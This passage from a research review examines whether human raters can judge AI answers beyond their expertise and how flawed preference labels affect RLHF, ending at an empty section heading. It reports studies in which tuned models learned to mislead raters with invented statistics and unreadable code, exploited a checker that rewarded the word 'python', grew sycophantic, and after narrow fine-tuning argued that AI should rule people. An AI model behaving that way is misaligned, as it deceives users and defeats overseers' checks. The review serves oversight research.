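The most direct recent measurement comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). In this study, 125 high school graduates judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew the basics of these subjects but couldn't be expected to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, in a session of about 20 minutes, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgment.

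Five groups of participants each saw different material along with the question and answer. The rates for wrong answers follow from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

| Material shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 39% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 52% | 35% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 55% | 24% | 60% |
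| An argument for the answer | 58% | 25% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 32% | 60% |

All five groups accepted about half of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that arguments on both sides help. This may be true, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

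An acceptance rate near 50% also doesn't show whether the raters' errors were random or systematic. They may all have been guessing on every item, or they may all have accepted the same half of the wrong answers.

Rejections of right answers matter more as models improve. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its raters, like the group that saw an argument for the answer, reject 25% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones. Then 92% of the answers they reject are right, because wrong answers are so rare. A developer who treated these rejections as evidence of error would mostly be penalizing correct answers.

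Raters do much better on questions within their ability. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to problems at the level of American high school mathematics contests. The students had first passed a placement test in mathematics and reading. They judged 84% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 81% when they also saw the model's justification. With about 150 judgments of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance. The answers weren't chosen to be easy, since half of them were wrong and AI judges had misjudged half of them from the answer alone.

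Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters in place of people to compare the justifications of seven language models. The more accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly when the answer was wrong. One reason could be that more accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot anyway. Zhu and colleagues partly account for this by separately scoring the answers that a rater misjudges without seeing the justification.

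Zhu and colleagues also followed a small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. Before it was tuned on preference data, AI raters that read its justifications caught 72% of the wrong answers to grade-school problems that had fooled a rater shown only the answer. After tuning, they caught 60%. The researchers suggest that tuning made the wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the errors. However, the AI raters' chance-corrected agreement with the students was only about 0.5, so the size of the drop might differ for people.

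### Experts and non-experts

If expertise protects raters from mistakes, experts and non-experts should disagree about the same answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians with ChatGPT on questions about drug treatment, had a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judge 70 pairs of answers. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, but the beginner reported factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. If the expert was right, the beginner missed errors in at least 7 of the 70 answers and the advanced evaluator in at least 16.

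The beginner picked nearly the same winners as the expert, which is encouraging for anyone who needs only the preference. But the beginner rated the physicians' language higher than ChatGPT's, and the better-written answer was usually the more accurate one. So we can't tell from this study which answer a beginner would prefer when the wrong one is better written.

Experts' ratings can also be hard to interpret when the answers differ in length. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists compared an AI answer of about 290 words with a human one of about 55. They rated the AI answer higher for both clinical accuracy and comprehensiveness. With only one pair of answers, we can't tell whether the AI answer was more accurate or just contained more. A systematic review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient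 Communication*, reports that AI answers tend to be longer than physicians' and that people often judge them more complete or helpful, despite occasional inaccuracies.

There is less evidence outside medicine. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for law, and the evidence on code comes mostly from Kabir and colleagues' small study, in which expertise had no detectable effect. The measurements above also used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models make fewer errors on questions like these, but it is unclear whether raters are any better at catching the errors that remain.

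### Why raters make the same mistakes

A rater who can't check an answer can still look for features that usually go with correctness, such as fluency, length, detail and confidence. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, though the group was small and came from one institution. Experts, too, often trust citations without checking them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of the ten specialists set out to check the full citations given by a system for answering scholarly questions. The others found wrong citations only by accident.

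A general impression of quality can also affect how raters judge the facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a response with the same model's response to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to say it contained factual errors, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, which could mean that assertiveness raises quality scores or that good answers sound more assertive.

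Judging by polish is a reasonable strategy as long as polish and correctness go together. Let v be the share of pairs in which the more polished answer is the correct one, and f the probability that a rater chooses the more polished answer. If f is the same on every pair, the rater's accuracy is

v × f + (1 − v) × (1 − f).

With v = 0.8 and f = 0.9, this gives the 74% accuracy of the lay raters in the worked example. If models learn to make wrong answers as polished as right ones, v falls to 0.5 and so does the raters' accuracy. If v falls to 0.3, they are right only 34% of the time, even though they judge answers the same way as before. An accuracy measured on last year's model may therefore not apply to this year's. Training on such raters' choices could lower v, because it rewards polish. Wen and co-authors tested this by comparing raters' errors before and after RLHF.

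Using the same cue also makes raters' errors correlated. With v = 0.8 and f = 0.9, two raters are both wrong on

0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 17%

of pairs. Two independent raters with the same accuracy would both be wrong on only 7% (0.26²). The raters don't need to talk to each other or share a false belief about programming. It is enough that they have all learned that good answers are usually well written.

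Raters' confidence may not indicate when they are wrong. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged arguments labeled as the work of a human, an AI or both. The labels biased their judgments, and their reported confidence was roughly the same whether or not an argument contained a fallacy.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Expertise is not a safe standard when the system is better than the experts. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in which physicians and an AI system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The hardest were 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Park (2026), in the South Korean news site iNews24, the system diagnosed 83% of them correctly. Physicians with textbooks and internet search diagnosed 36% correctly, and physicians without them diagnosed 22%.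 On emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians were right 47% of the time.

The physicians were generalists working alone. As Sizov (2026) notes on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and the study didn't test them. The results therefore don't rule out that some human experts could judge the system. The results also come from simulations, but Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual emergency cases.

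Suppose a physician with the average accuracy of 36% marks the system's diagnoses by comparing them with their own. The system is right in 83% of the hard cases, so it is right and the physician wrong in at least 47% of them (83 − 36). The physician would therefore mark at least 57% of the system's correct diagnoses as wrong (47 / 83). If a developer trained the system on these marks as gold answers, it would move towards the physician's level.

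However, checking a proposed diagnosis is easier than thinking of it. A physician who would never have suspected a rare disease may know which blood test confirms it. Microsoft's comparison measured how often physicians found the right diagnosis, so we can't use it to estimate how often they would accept a wrong one or reject a right one. Suppose a physician chooses between the right diagnosis and a wrong one, and recognizes the right one only in the 36% of cases they could have solved. If they guess in the rest, they are right 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). If they choose a persuasive wrong diagnosis in 90% of the rest, they are right 42% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.1).

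How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the problem. A programmer can try both fixes for the file upload in a few minutes, and anyone with a calculator can check that two numbers multiply to a third. But a long physics solution may have one wrong step that a reader can find only by understanding the whole solution. Palod and colleagues' participants saw the answers, often with the full reasoning, but did little better than guessing.

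### Sources, instructions and time

Reference materials raised the physicians' accuracy in Microsoft's study from 22% to 36%. In an experiment by Kim and co-authors, cited by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong AI answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But sources help only if raters use them. Hosking and colleagues' raters had all of Wikipedia available and still missed most of the errors, perhaps because they couldn't look much up in three minutes.

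Instructions can direct raters' attention. When Hosking and colleagues asked raters to check for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely than those of raters without a checklist. Adding a checklist takes little effort and probably helps with errors raters can recognize, but it can't help someone who doesn't know that a claim about browser security is false.

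Making raters more suspicious doesn't make up for their lack of knowledge, because they may then reject right answers too. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo and co-authors in which interventions reduced overreliance on AI advice but didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on it.

The effects of extra time and training are less clear, because none of these experiments varied them. The undergraduates who judged 84% of mathematics answers correctly had passed a test. Their result shows the value of selecting raters who know the subject, but it doesn't show whether training can produce such raters. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, examples and a trained group of raters could partly prevent raters' general impression of an answer from influencing their judgments of fact.

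Zhu and colleagues' experiments with AI raters suggest that new information helps raters more than better presentation. Rewriting a justification in a different style, or adding wording that matched the model's real confidence, did not consistently help raters catch errors. Raters did better when the rewritten justification drew on several other attempts at the same mathematics problem, which could reveal contradictions, or on an outside fact check. AI-written critiques and debates can also give raters information they could not have found themselves.

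## What happens to models fine-tuned on systematically wrong judgments?

A developer can train on thousands of mistaken labels and still get a good model, as long as the mistakes aren't all in the same direction. But when raters judge answers beyond their expertise, many of their mistakes are biased in the same direction.

### Random flips and shared mistakes

Suppose raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, and a software fault then flips 20% of their labels at random. The better answer now wins in

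0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the records. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39 and a 68% preference to 0.75. The fault has cut the difference nearly in half, but the better answer still gets the higher reward. Flipping a share f of the labels multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2f, so the direction survives as long as f is below one half. With about four times as many labels, the developer could be as certain of the direction as before.

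Now suppose there is no software fault, but raters prefer the right answer 85% of the time when they can check it and 35% of the time when they can't. If a share u of the pairs is uncheckable, the right answer wins in

0.85 × (1 − u) + 0.35 × u = 0.85 − 0.5u

of the records. This falls below one half when u is more than 70%. A reward model that can't tell the two kinds of pair apart will then give wrong answers the higher reward on both. If 80% of the pairs are uncheckable, right answers win 45% of the comparisons, and more data only make the wrong result more certain.

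A reward model that can distinguish checkable pairs from uncheckable ones will learn to favor right answers on the checkable pairs and wrong answers on the uncheckable ones, whatever the share of each. It can therefore do worse than a model that can't distinguish them. When half of the pairs are uncheckable, right answers win 60% of all comparisons, so the model that can't distinguish them ranks the right answer first on every pair, including those that raters usually get wrong.

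### Why tuning finds the errors

A reward model that is right about most responses can still do a lot of harm, because tuning makes the responses it overrates more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual goal of RLHF, with τ as the constant that multiplies the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The model that achieves this goal perfectly gives each response the probability

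tuned probability = original probability × exp(r / τ) / Z,

where r is the response's reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to the file upload question are polished and wrong, and that the reward model scores them 1 higher than the correct answers. After tuning with τ = 1, the wrong answers make up 23% of the total. With τ = 0.5 they make up 45%, and with τ = 0.2 they make up 94%. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has the same effect without any tuning. If the developer generates 16 answers and keeps the best by reward, the result is wrong 81% of the time.

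A developer who had checked the reward model on the original model's answers would have found an error affecting only a tenth of them. But tuning makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, and overrated answers are disproportionately common among those.

Fine-tuning can amplify even a slight bias in raters' judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers a bias that moves raters from 50% to 53% in favor of one of two equally good replies. The reward difference is only 0.12. But if the original model gives the two replies equally often, a model tuned with τ = 0.1 gives the favored one 77% of the time.

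Tuning can make wrong answers more common even when their average reward is lower than that of correct ones. Suppose that nine in ten of the wrong answers score 1 below the correct ones and the tenth scores 3 above them. The wrong answers are worse by 0.6 on average, yet with τ = 0.5 their share of all answers rises from 10% to 82%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few highest-scoring ones. If the original model never gives a wrong answer to a question, though, tuning has no wrong answers to amplify.

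Shapira and colleagues looked for such errors in public reward models. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, and for each they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, agreement had the higher average reward. They then sampled N answers to each prompt from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others. The direction of the reward error therefore predicted the direction of the change in behavior, consistent with the theory.

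### Experiments with random and targeted noise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, after flipping up to half of the labels at random. With 10% flipped, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on held-out pairs. The average reward difference between chosen and rejected replies shrank faster, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the damage. That difference halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

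Wu also flipped 30% of the labels in chosen places. The table shows how often training on the flipped labels changed which reply the smaller reward model rated higher.

| Labels flipped | Preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| The 30% of pairs with the largest reward differences | 23% |
| The 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

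Flipping the labels on the closest pairs did almost as much damage as randomizing every label. Wu's explanation is that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs. If so, the overall error rate is a poor measure of the harm, since raters probably make most of their errors on close pairs.

Wu generated 64 chatbot replies to each of 200 prompts and picked the one that a corrupted reward model scored highest. With half of the labels flipped, the picks scored no better than random replies on a reward model trained on the unflipped labels, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more replies. The unflipped labels are unreliable too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, and the people Wu recruited agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time.

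Two other papers confirm that reward learning withstands a lot of random error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a third of 300,000 simulated labels differed from the noise-free ones. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, though slightly less cleanly, which the paper attributes to needing more comparisons to average out the noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.80 on a standard test when a quarter of its training labels were random, 0.76 when half were, and 0.53, close to chance, when all of them were.

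*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that a "systematic shift" in the ratings made almost no difference. The shift was a calibration error, like that of a rater who marks everything a little too high but still ranks the better answer first. The result therefore doesn't extend to systematic errors that reverse the ranking, which are more dangerous.

Random and systematic errors differ most sharply in their effects when a program or an AI judge decides which answers earn a reward during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such checkers and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse. In an experiment by Egashira and co-authors, a faulty checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with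 86% under a faultless checker. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a case in which the errors grew during training. Mahmoud and co-authors had a weak AI judge grade medical answers against a list of criteria and rewarded the model for each criterion met. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. No human rater took part in these experiments, but a rater who favors polished answers is much like the faulty checker that rewarded "python". Both reward something that has little to do with correctness and that a model can easily produce.

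### Raters before and after RLHF

If tuning makes a model's wrong answers more convincing, the same raters should judge its answers less accurately after tuning. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after tuning.

The researchers used two tasks. Each item in the reading task had a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Thirty-five raters, all native English speakers experienced in reading and question-answering, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage available. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program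 was correct and could run it on tests of their own. Raters earned more money for correct judgments in both tasks. To determine which judgments were correct, the researchers used the answers of readers without a time limit for the reading task and full sets of tests, averaging 34 per problem, for the programming task.

The models were small ones with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned them with three different rewards:

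- For reading, one reward model came from human judgments of answers and arguments on this same task.
- A second reading reward model came from general preferences that users had expressed on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses.
- For programming, there were too few human judgments to train on. A pilot study had found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

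Raters approved more outputs after tuning in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs approved (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
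| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on reading and 18 points more often on programming. With the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance.

The tuned models' errors were harder to spot, even though the raters hadn't become careless. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions for both models, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's outputs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The original reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted to the other, which gave its errors away, while the tuned model stuck to its answer and backed it with invented statistics or passages quoted out of context. The tuned programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so raters couldn't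 follow the logic and had to rely on tests. In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions that were rewarded only for correct outputs. These became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than tuning in general, were the cause.

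### What the missing stories change

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. During tuning, the program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They used another language model to check the shortened stories and estimated that about 88% of the training questions had become unanswerable. The reward models were given none of the story. The model being tuned therefore rarely had enough text to determine the right answer, and the reward models had no text to check it against, so tuning could produce little besides convincing arguments.

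Chandna and colleagues then re-ran one of the three settings, reading with the general reward. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

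The critique attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but its results don't quite support this. When the researchers cut the stories short again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must explain part of the difference. The missing text clearly explains why the original model learned so little.

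The re-run also had no human study, so we don't know whether raters would find the model's wrong answers (28% of the total) more convincing than before. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't re-run that task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its result.

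The original researchers replied that they had made the rewards flawed on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article, and that they had never prompted or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They added that truncating long texts is common in popular training software. Imitating rushed raters is a fair reason to hide the story from the reward model, though the original paper should have mentioned it. It doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer the question, because a rater's lack of time doesn't affect what the model can read.

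The human measurements remain valid, since raters did accept more wrong outputs from the tuned models. But the study is weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF has this effect. It supports the narrower claim that tuning makes a model's errors harder to catch when the model can't learn to be right and its reward depends on sounding right. Real training comes closest to these conditions on problems that are too hard for the model and that raters can't check.

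### When users supply the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of this reward from that of the other changes.

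OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. Similarly, testing a model with a panel of lay raters can't reveal that it has learned to exploit lay raters.

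This episode is evidence about users, not the paid raters who supply most of the data discussed in this report. Users rate answers to their own questions, often on personal matters, and nobody has asked them to judge whether the answers are correct. A paid rater usually follows instructions to compare answers to a stranger's question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that reward models learn more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person is more likely to hold any mistaken belief the prompt contains. If they are right, results from user feedback overstate the problem with independent raters, although those raters can share a user's misconceptions.

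### Doing better than the supervisor

In the example where half of the pairs were uncheckable, raters were right 60% of the time and the reward model was right every time. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether something similar happens in practice, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small language model in place of the people. A model about as capable as GPT-2 learned a task and labeled new examples, and the researchers fine-tuned the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result as the share of the gap recovered:

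(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy that the large model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. It recovered nearly 80% when the training method also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels. But plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, as a reward model does.

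The large model did better than its supervisor because it had already learned a lot about the tasks in its earlier training. The labels mainly had to indicate which task to do, and the small model's mistakes didn't form a pattern that was easier to learn than the right answers. Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes might be different, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing could easily predict what people will wrongly believe, and could learn to do that instead of answering correctly. A preference for polished answers is an especially simple pattern to learn.

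Later work supports the idea that the kind of mistake matters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that students gained more from a weaker supervisor when the two knew different things. They also found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes it harder to find a supervisor whose mistakes the student doesn't share.

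Gupta and Joshi review experiments that show the same contrast with automatic checkers instead of human supervisors. Lv and co-authors trained a model on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on a standard test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. It learned nothing when the rewards were reversed on half of the questions. Not every model tolerates this much error, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

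Some of the tolerance may come from what the models learned before fine-tuning. Shao and co-authors gave random rewards to a mathematics model from the same family, Qwen, and its accuracy on that test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems from their opening words. A model that has already learned the answers is not getting them from its supervisor, so this kind of tolerance would help only on questions the model could already answer.

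Zhu and Kang trained a model on answer keys in which some or all of the correct answers were replaced with wrong ones the model itself tended to give. This resembles a supervisor who shares the student's misconceptions. Accuracy across five mathematics tests fell steadily as more of the key was wrong, by 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8 points when all of them were meant to be wrong (though about a sixth of these turned out to be right). A method for correcting noisy rewards failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

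Models can also learn their own most common mistakes. In a method by Zuo and co-authors, a model answers each mathematics problem many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and so rightly earned nothing. This protection disappears when there are only two options, as in a preference pair, because every wrong vote then matches a wrong majority. It can also weaken during training. In one run by He and co-authors, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

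### When wrong advice spreads to other topics

The models discussed so far made the same kinds of mistakes as their supervisors or exploited those mistakes. Experiments with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, have also found harmful behavior on topics unrelated to the training examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it praised dictators or argued that AI should rule over people. Training on the same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

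Wrong advice in plain language can do the same. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the tuned models' answers to unrelated questions were harmful. A common explanation is that the examples make the model more likely to respond as a careless or malicious adviser would, and such an adviser behaves badly on other topics too. The class exercise in Betley and colleagues' study fits this explanation because it gave the assistant an innocent reason to write the same code.

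Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that many studies in this area aren't yet a firm enough basis for important safety decisions.

These results don't apply directly to raters who prefer wrong answers. The fine-tuned models learned to reproduce bad advice word for word, and nearly every example was bad. In preference training, a rater only ranks responses that a model has already written, and most of the rankings are usually right. Even a wrong ranking tends to have an innocent explanation, such as the polish of the preferred response. A reward model can fit the rater's choice in the file upload pair just by rewarding polish. The likely result is a model that writes polished answers whether or not they are correct, rather than one that gives harmful advice on purpose.

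The line between the two kinds of training isn't absolute, however. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers in narrow areas, and it too became misaligned on other topics. They designed the grader to reward bad answers, whereas sincere raters reward them by mistake. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its normal behavior, but a developer has to know which examples are good.

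## Where can a standard of correctness come from when raters cannot check the work?

If raters can't tell which examples are good, the developer needs another source of correct answers. For a few kinds of work, a computer can provide them.

### Proofs that nobody has read

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

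The certification rests on four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

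A developer can use such a checker to measure competence. Mathematicians judge a set of claimed proofs, the checker then tests each proof, and each mathematician's score is the share of their judgments that match the checker's results. A mistake shared by every mathematician would lower all of their scores, whereas Dawid-Skene would treat it as the right answer.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A month earlier, OpenAI had released Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For one recent proof about finite groups, the essential definitions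 take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the hardest definitions.

Proof checkers can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that discoveries of bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. In response, Breitner wrote one of the two formally verified checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

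For code, the usual mechanical check is a set of tests that the rater doesn't see, like those Wen and colleagues used. Tests can prove that a program is wrong, but they can rarely rule out every bug. If half of the programs are broken and the hidden tests miss a tenth of those, 5% of the answer key is wrong, and every error marks a broken program as correct. This makes raters who accept too many programs look better than they are.

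Outcomes can also serve as an answer key, such as a biopsy for a diagnosis or the event itself for a forecast. But they arrive late and are often available only for advice that someone followed. Luck also affects them. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecast gives it 70% while another gives it 40%. The worse forecast will look better 30% of the time, so even a rater who always picked the better forecast would score only 70% on such pairs.

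### Does competence carry over?

Mechanical checks cover little beyond mathematics and code, and a developer who measures raters on those subjects can't assume that the scores hold for legal advice. A programmer may get nearly every coding pair right by running the code but could be wrong on most other pairs, as in the earlier example of checkable and uncheckable pairs.

Direct evidence is scarce. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four short reasoning tests and had them answer specialist questions with a chatbot's help. Accuracy on the specialist questions correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at syllogisms, but not detectably with the other two tests. Each person answered only four specialist questions, so luck would have weakened any correlation. The tests were also quite unlike the main task. Still, choosing raters by such tests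 would probably not help much.

A better approach is to use work that someone can check, but prevent the raters from checking it. For instance, a developer could forbid raters to run code and then score their judgments against hidden tests.

### Experts held back for the audit

Sandwiching applies the same idea to work that only experts can check. Cotra proposed it in 2021, and it is named for a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a design in which a non-expert supervises the model using the technique being tested, and an expert who can reliably evaluate the output takes no part until the end. The result is the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. If the non-experts are raters, the experts' verdicts are an answer key for the items the raters can't check.

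In an early test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. This strategy raises scores without anyone evaluating the chatbot's answers, and it stops working once the chatbot can correctly answer every question that the people can.

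Their own first experiment used questions whose answers the participants were unlikely to know, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning the chatbot. Copying the chatbot's direct answers would have scored 75%.

The second experiment allowed much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

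A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would also have scored 75% while catching no errors, so an audit should report accuracy on the model's wrong answers separately.

Sandwiching stops working when no expert can judge the output. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that span several specialties, where a cardiologist might not know the right answer but could rule out one of the options. In a simple version of the calculation, each question has four options and experts rule out one wrong option, chosen at random. A model with accuracy A will pick the ruled-out option with probability (1 − A) / 3. If it does this on 10% of questions, its accuracy is 70%. But experts find absurd options easier to rule out, and a model rarely picks those, so the estimate may be too high. The method also adds nothing when there are only two options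 and one is right, because ruling out the wrong one identifies the right answer.

### Raters with AI assistance

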